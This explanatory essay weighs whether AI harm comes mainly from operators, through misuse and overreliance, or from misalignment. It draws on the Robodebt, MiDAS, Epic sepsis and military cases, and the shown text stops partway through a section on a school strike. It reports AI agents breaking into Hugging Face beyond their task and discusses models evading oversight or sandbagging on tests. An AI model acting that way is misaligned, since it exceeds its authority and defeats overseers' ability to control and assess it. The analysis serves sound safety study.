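# Is AI dangerous mainly through its human operators?

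## What does it mean to say that the danger lies in the operators?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to run scams and write malicious software, and companies and public offices act on fabricated answers from these systems. A common view among security practitioners is that AI is dangerous mainly because its human operators misuse it, trust it too much or fail to take precautions. Another view is that capable AI systems can cause serious harm that nobody asked for, even when their operators are careful.

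The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2026. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), while security practitioners largely saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. OpenAI at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later attributed it to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) replied that this kind of language risks giving the company a defence. In September,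 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, warning that nobody yet knows how to control systems that are improving so quickly (NPR, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026).

Some of this is a dispute about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using "operator", "misaligned" and "mainly" in different senses.

### Developers, operators and users

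A developer is the organisation that builds and trains an AI system. An operator is the person or organisation that puts the system to use and decides what it may do. A user gives the system requests within the limits the operator sets. When a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, the software company is the developer, the hospital is the operator and the radiologist is the user. One party can hold several roles. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is both operator and user, and a developer testing its own model is also its operator. In July, OpenAI was both developer and operator, because it had trained the models and also decided how tightly to confine them and how closely to watch them.

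The operator's decisions matter more when the system is an agent, an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, without anyone approving each one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence, notes that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. Operators who test agents on risky tasks therefore usually run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

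### Four routes to harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malware or flood a country with disinformation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that the system may work exactly as its developer designed it. The use is harmful because of the user's intention.

Overreliance is trusting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Nobody intends the bad result. The system makes an error, and a person or institution fails to catch it. People miss such errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or to stop looking for errors. For example, a chatbot may invent court cases, and a lawyer may file a brief citing them without noticing that they are fake.

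An AI system is misaligned when it pursues outcomes that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A system pursues an outcome if it repeatedly takes steps that bring the outcome closer and tries another way when one fails, whether or not it has feelings or malice. One source of misalignment is training by reward, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score doesn't fully match what the developer wants, the model can learn to raise it in ways the developer never wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

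People who accept this definition can still disagree about when it applies. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security professor Alan Woodward denied that OpenAI's agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, answered that hacking another company was never among the acceptable ways to do the task. Hobbhahn's view fits the definition above better, because an operator's intentions normally cover how a task gets done as well as whether it gets done.

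Lastly, wide adoption of AI can have effects that no single actor causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. This helped start the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might put similar pressure on a nuclear-armed state if it made hidden missiles easier to find. A state that feared losing its missiles in a first strike would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis.

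Other authors cut the field differently. Bengio and colleagues use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is misuse under another name. "Malfunctions", however, covers both a chatbot that invents facts and an AI system that escapes human control, so it joins the two things that the dispute about operators needs to keep apart. Automation bias, meanwhile, falls under systemic risks, together with effects on jobs. The lawyer's brief would land in two categories, with the invented cases under malfunctions and the failure to check them under systemic risks. ("Systemic risk" has yet another meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

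"Loss of control" has a strict sense and a looser one. Bengio and colleagues use it only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not do this. In the debate of autumn 2026, the term commonly means that an AI system acts outside its operator's authority and the operator cannot promptly stop it. An event can easily meet this looser definition without coming close to the strict one.

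*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the four routes by dividing risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It holds that severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. That is reasonable for an organisation that does the testing, but critics of institutional AI use mostly worry about organisations that don't.

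*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", offers a more useful distinction for this question. It separates harms from incompetence, which arise because a system does its task badly, from harms from misdirected competence, which arise because a system is very good at something. Its example of incompetence is predictive policing, where software that forecasts crime learns shallow or biased associations from its data. Its example of misdirected competence is a future system that pursues goals contrary to human interests and is too capable for people to stop. Misuse also mostly belongs with competence, since a fraudster, for example, needs a program that writes convincing letters.

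| Route to harm | Does anyone intend the harm? | Category in Bengio and colleagues | Is the system bad or good at what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Malicious use | Usually good |
| Overreliance | No | Malfunctions (the error), systemic risks (the failure to check) | Bad |
| Misalignment | No | Malfunctions | Good, towards the wrong outcome |
| Wide adoption | No | Systemic risks | Either |

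The distinction between incompetence and misdirected competence matters in practice because reducing the first can worsen the second. Training a model to invent fewer facts helps the people who rely on it. But Jha and colleagues point out that a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation may also be better at evading oversight, or at deliberately underperforming on tests for dangerous abilities. They present this as a question for experiment and have not measured the size of the effect.

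Real cases seldom involve only one route to harm. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. They treat accidents, corporate indifference and competitive pressure as factors that worsen every kind of risk.

### The trivial thesis and the testable one

If "operators" includes everyone who had a hand in the system, no incident could count against the claim that the danger lies in the operators. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". In one sense this is plainly true, because people chose the training data, wrote the code and switched the system on. No harm from AI would therefore have happened without some human decision. The same is true of every collapsed bridge and every side effect of a medicine, but that doesn't show whether the engineers or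 chemists could have known better.

Nguyen and colleagues are writing about liability, and the broad form of the claim is useful there because they want investigators to start from what OpenAI's managers decided. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that companies should be liable for what their agents do, but add that recognising this responsibility does not solve the problem of preventing the next incident. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if no owner could have held the dog back.

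Nguyen and colleagues also make a narrower claim that can be tested. They describe the July incident as a set of conventional failures of safeguards, the technical and organisational measures that limit what a system can do and detect when it exceeds those limits. They see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. Extended to AI in general, the claim is that competent and well-meaning operators would avoid nearly all the harm.

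The thesis becomes trivial again unless "competent" and "avoid" are defined carefully. "Competent" has to mean using the safeguards that a good organisation knows about and has the resources to use at the time. If every operator whose system does harm counts as incompetent, the thesis is true by definition. "Avoid" has to mean avoiding the harm while still getting most of the benefit, because any operator can avoid all the harm by never switching the system on.

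The developer's part also needs separate treatment. In a forum discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction), participants considered harm that is negligent but unintended, which doesn't fit neatly under either "accident" or "misuse". One participant, Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Boeing built the aircraft and airlines operated them, so blaming Boeing means blaming human beings, but it doesn't show that a more careful airline would have prevented the crashes. Similarly, a developer's carelessness in training a model is a human failing that may put even a careful operator at risk.

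In other cases, much of the danger comes from the pressure people are under. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone in 2018, and commentators first blamed its "incredibly brittle" vision. Later investigations, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors'. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more or better engineers might have helped, but the incentives would have remained, and incentives can push even well-intentioned and competent people into risky choices. Where that is true, the testable thesis fails even though no machine pursued an outcome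 of its own, so evidence against the view that blames operators is not necessarily evidence for misalignment.

### Three meanings of "mainly"

Someone who says that AI is dangerous "mainly" through its operators may mean that most of the harm so far has come through them. This is the easiest version of the claim to believe, and even someone who fears misaligned AI above everything else could accept it. Testing it requires counting harms, and incident databases are poorly suited to that. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, although systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

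The claim may instead be a forecast about the largest expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills ten million people carries the same expected loss as the certain deaths of ten thousand. A long record of ordinary cases therefore cannot settle the forecast, because one improbable disaster could outweigh them all. Considering disasters does not by itself make misalignment the larger danger, because misuse could also be catastrophic. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future agents that are generally intelligent, poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by the people it serves.

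"Mainly" may also be advice about where effort does the most good, which can differ from where most harm has come from or is expected to come from. Even if careless smokers cause most of a city's house fires, changing the building code might save more houses than trying to change smokers' habits. Kapoor and Narayanan think additional money is more likely to be effective in AI control, meaning methods for confining and monitoring agents, than in alignment. One can accept that advice and still believe that the agents in July were thoroughly misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Without further protection, a system that follows instructions more faithfully will also do so for a criminal.

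All three claims also need to be tied to a time period. Woodward was talking about one agent in one month, whereas Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", so both could be right. Jha and colleagues observe that researchers concerned with the long run expect AI's current incompetence to be temporary. If it is, the share of harm from overreliance on bad systems should fall as the systems improve, and the share from misuse and misalignment, which both depend on competence, should rise.

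Even people who study AI find it hard to judge how fast that might happen. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as "akin to a separate species". They still defend that framework, but in September 2026 they conceded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

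## How do institutions cause harm with systems that work badly?

Government offices and hospitals have often relied on automated systems that worked badly, and courts, researchers and public inquiries have examined some of these cases. They tend to follow the same course. An institution buys or builds a system because someone has promised savings or better results, and nobody checks how well it works on the people it will be used on. The institution then applies it to far more people than its staff could have assessed, treats the output as correct unless those people prove it wrong, and offers no appeal that most of them can use.

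Each step increases the harm from the earlier ones. A calculation that is wrong for one person in five does far more damage if a computer sends out 20,000 letters a week than if a clerk checks every result before acting on it.

### Australia's Robodebt

In May 2015, the Australian government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and found 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years.

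The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that later investigated the scheme, reported that the comparison was not new. Staff had previously picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to remove the need for these staff.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year. If the person supplied nothing more detailed, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then studies for the other 13 and claims benefits with no income. Averaging assigns the student A$500 in every fortnight. The student then appears to have hidden A$6,500 of income while claiming benefits, although every declaration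 was true. An expert who reported to the Commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people it contacted responded, so it could expect the system to average most people's income by default. It launched the online version in September 2016 anyway, without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. It then went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week.

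In its letters, the department told people to account for earnings from as long as five years before, though its website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many people had moved house and never saw a letter, and the system automatically raised debts against them. Others confirmed online that their yearly earnings figure was right, without any warning that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. Some of them probably did owe money, but the department couldn't tell which ones from an averaged figure.

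Appealing was hard because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Some people still reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department fixed those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish.

Robodebt ended in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected.

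Overreliance on the machine explains only part of this, because officials also hid a flaw they knew about. In 2014, in-house lawyers at a second department warned that averaging might conflict with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

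### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had made nearly the same mistake a few years earlier. After the state's auditor found that its Unemployment Insurance Agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, the agency hired technology companies to automate its checks (University of Michigan, 2024). The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), launched in October 2013.

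MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly income over the weeks of the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. When the result conflicted with the claim, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Certain answers triggered an automatic finding of fraud, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. So did failing to reply, according to a later appeals ruling on FindLaw. According to an earlier appeals decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the system gave claimants no explanation of why they were suspected, and no human took part in the finding. The state took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds, and many of those who later sued had lost their homes.

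The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. It then reviewed 62,784 fraud cases that the claimants had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed about 34,000 of them (85%). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier look at only some of the cases. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had flagged possible fraud and passed the file to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of those.

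An investigator therefore seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. The comparison is rough because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Automation bias could explain some of the investigators' mistakes, as it could in military uses of AI, but even a perfectly sceptical investigator would have got many cases wrong with only averaged wages to go on.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. Three months earlier, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaging wages over a quarter. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and both come from the agency that made the errors. The agency began refunding US$20.8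 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a separate US$20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Can AI be to blame where there was none?

Robodebt used simple income averaging and no AI. The Commission described its automation as a set of rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The software had faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but it averaged income as specified. MiDAS also relied on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that people write in advance.

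This weakens both cases as evidence that AI is dangerous. Robodebt does not belong in a tally of AI harms, because the harm came from dividing people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Better AI would not have fixed the scheme, because nobody can work out from a yearly total which fortnights a student worked.

The case does support the view that blames operators. The safeguard was well known, since the same department had been checking discrepancies with employers for years. Keeping it would have cost little. The Commission thought that the roughly 20,000 files staff already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Competent and well-meaning officials would have kept the safeguard and avoided the harm.

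AI lets institutions automate more kinds of judgment. Rules are enough to compare two columns of figures, but a system usually has to learn patterns from data to recognise a voice or estimate a patient's risk of illness. Its operator may then be unable to find a flaw by reading the rules.

### Why a good detector accuses mostly innocent people

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false accusations if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a welfare agency has 100,000 claimants and 1% of them cheat. It buys a detector that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

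| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies almost 95% of claimants correctly, and a salesman could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet of the 5,850 people it flags, 4,950, or about 85%, are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber cheats 99 to 1, so the small share of honest people it wrongly flags is a larger group than the large share of cheats it catches.

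Even a large improvement in the detector can leave many innocent people among those it flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants instead of 5%, just over half of the people it flags are still innocent. That rate has to fall to about 0.1% before only a tenth of them are.

The value of such a detector depends on how the agency uses its flags. If a flag only prompts staff to look at the file, the agency has narrowed its search from 100,000 files to 5,850 and will find most of the cheats among them. But if the agency treats a flag as a finding of fraud, 4,950 honest people have to prove their innocence.

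### Epic's sepsis predictor

The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to predict which patients will develop it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to do this in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the model learned from data. Epic fitted a statistical formula to patient records from three healthcare organisations, and the model gave each patient a regularly updated risk score between 0 and 100.

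Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic's own figure was 0.76, but a 2021 study of patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals found 0.63. (Tech Brew (2021) wrongly reported these figures as the share of correct answers.) The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in that study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

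A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found a reason the model could look much better than it was. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could raise its score after a doctor had acted and still be counted as correctly predicting sepsis. The researchers tested this on 77,582 hospital stays by evaluating the model three times, each time removing more of the scores that came too late to be useful.

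| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign that doctors were treating or testing for it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study, so an alert gave a doctor who didn't yet suspect sepsis essentially no information. The antibiotics input may not explain the whole drop, because the model also had less data early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, but only from 0.60 to 0.51.

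Epic's definition of sepsis added to the problem. It relied on sepsis-related treatment, as the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes, so a model could score well under that definition by predicting what doctors would do.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic defended the model by citing published work from other hospitals, where it had reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes. Those results don't necessarily contradict the Michigan findings, because a hospital that reorganises its care around sepsis alerts may treat patients sooner even if the model ranks their risk poorly. Kamran and colleagues didn't count injured patients. They warn that false alarms could lead to needless antibiotics and draw attention away from people who are ill. This is plausible, but the evidence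 of harm is much weaker than for Robodebt or MiDAS.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Epic, the developer, chose the flawed input. The hospitals operated the tool, and a hospital with its own data scientists could find the flaw, as Michigan's researchers did. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the tool before hospitals used it, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. A small hospital that trusted a major supplier was arguably less to blame than the supplier.

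### Does the system work at all?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI skip the question of whether a system works. They begin with Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy after Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged him for fraud. The state took two years to clear him.

Raji and colleagues argue that critics of AI products, like the sellers, assume the products work. Someone who asks whether a hiring program treats men and women equally, or whether it can explain its decisions, has often taken for granted that those decisions are good enough to use. A product that doesn't work has little benefit to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market. Raji and colleagues add that whether a product works is often easier to measure than whether it is ethical, so a regulator or a court can do more with the answer.

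They support this with 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, sorted by what had gone wrong. Some systems were built to do the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in conditions their designers hadn't foreseen, or lacked the abilities their sellers advertised. In one British case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams in place of visa applicants. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office had nobody able to check the results, but started cancelling visas.

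Raji and colleagues also count a missing appeals process as an engineering failure, arguing that designers who expect errors should build in a way to catch them. Idaho's system for setting disability benefits had people reviewing appeals, but they would look at its result and conclude that questioning it was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

The 283 cases show many ways a system can fail, but not how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues selected them from a larger database for having failed. They also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", since a system has to work before it can work too well. That was a fair point about the products in their sample, but it is now out of date. In July 2026, a laboratory's agents worked well enough to break into Hugging Face. Poor systems have not disappeared, though, and a welfare office can still run a bad fraud detector.

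### Do these harms shrink as systems improve?

Comparing two versions of Epic's sepsis model directly tests whether better technology reduces the harm from incompetence. Epic released the second version in 2022 and could tune it to each hospital's patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

The new version did better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic appears to have largely fixed the worst flaw.

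Most alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Sepsis is rare enough that even a good model raises many false alarms. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because the new version is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

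Hospitals have been slow to switch to Epic's better second version. In August 2025, nearly three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first, by Epic's own count. By then, several independent studies had found that the first version performed poorly.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less total harm, which also depends on how many people the system screens and what each error does to them. In the welfare example, suppose the agency halves the detector's false alarm rate to 2.5% and, encouraged by this, screens three times as many people. The detector would then flag 7,425 honest claimants instead of 4,950. What happens to them depends on the institution. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain the process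 in plain language, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules. None of this requires better AI. Michigan's automatic fraud findings and Australia's averaged debts ended because officials stopped them, not because the software improved.

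## Why do people act on a machine's wrong answer?

Robodebt did so much damage partly because the department had removed the staff who used to check its results. Many institutions still have someone review a machine's output before acting on it. A radiologist reads the scan as well as the software's suggestion, and an officer approves the list of targets. Review protects people only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong.

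Automation bias makes people less likely to catch a machine's mistake. It takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as prescribing a suggested drug when the patient's notes record an allergy to it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, such as overlooking a tumour that the software didn't mark. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because there is no bad suggestion to point to.

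Researchers first described the bias in aviation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias by how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to think about. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. Bengio and colleagues add that some people consider the machine's judgement better than their own. These people are often right, and when a system is usually correct, most checks find no errors, so a busy reviewer has good reason to spend the time elsewhere.

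### Experiments with doctors

Researchers can measure the bias by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest of these experiments. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

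Wrong AI suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 80% to 20%. The share fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't apply directly to a clinic, because the AI product was fictitious and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, a rate a hospital would probably notice.

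*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, examined whether doctors trained in AI still follow its wrong answers. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

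Doctors given unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the drop in the averages. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone.

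Unlike older software, language models also give reasons and sources, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, the doctor saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could revise the original choice.

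CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, the doctors had good reason to take sources seriously. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 66% otherwise. Because a supporting source usually accompanies a good answer, it can also make people less careful when the answer is bad.

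Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a wrong judgement after right advice less often, in 29. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

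*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice that found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot wholesale. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This comparison doesn't show how often doctors would catch a wrong answer, because it covered their notes in general and didn't single out the cases in which the chatbot was mistaken.

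Explaining the machine's reasoning doesn't reliably keep people from acting on its errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A second opinion from other machines looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two additions together, so either could have produced the gain, and the traffic light will fail whenever the other models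 share ChatGPT's mistake.

The doctors in Pakistan were trained, had other resources and could ignore the machine, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Telling individual operators to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard. The doctors in the later trial reasoned better when ChatGPT's recommendations came with information about how far to trust them. A busy doctor can't easily gather this information alone, so the institution that runs the system has to provide it.

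### The report about a Chinese ship

The same kind of error nearly led to a military confrontation in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

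The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific who had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the cargo. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN the military then planned to intercept the ship. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and the other two described military aircraft already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source called the report "entirely false" and told CNN it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

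A human check stopped the operation before anyone boarded. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with finding that AI had generated the report, but it is unclear whether this was the analyst who had used the chatbot or a colleague. It is also unclear whether a routine review exposed the error or someone happened to ask where the claim came from. This matters because a routine review would probably catch the next such report, while a chance question might not.

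The case supports the view that people can contain a machine's errors, but only just. The analyst passed on a wrong answer about the manifest, and enough people believed it for the military to start preparing an operation, so any checks at those earlier stages had failed. This was an error of commission, and in principle easy to correct, because a person could have read the manifest and compared it with the answer.

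### The school in Minab

Nobody stopped the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths. By late September the United States had not officially accepted responsibility, although the admiral heading US Central Command, which ran the war, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

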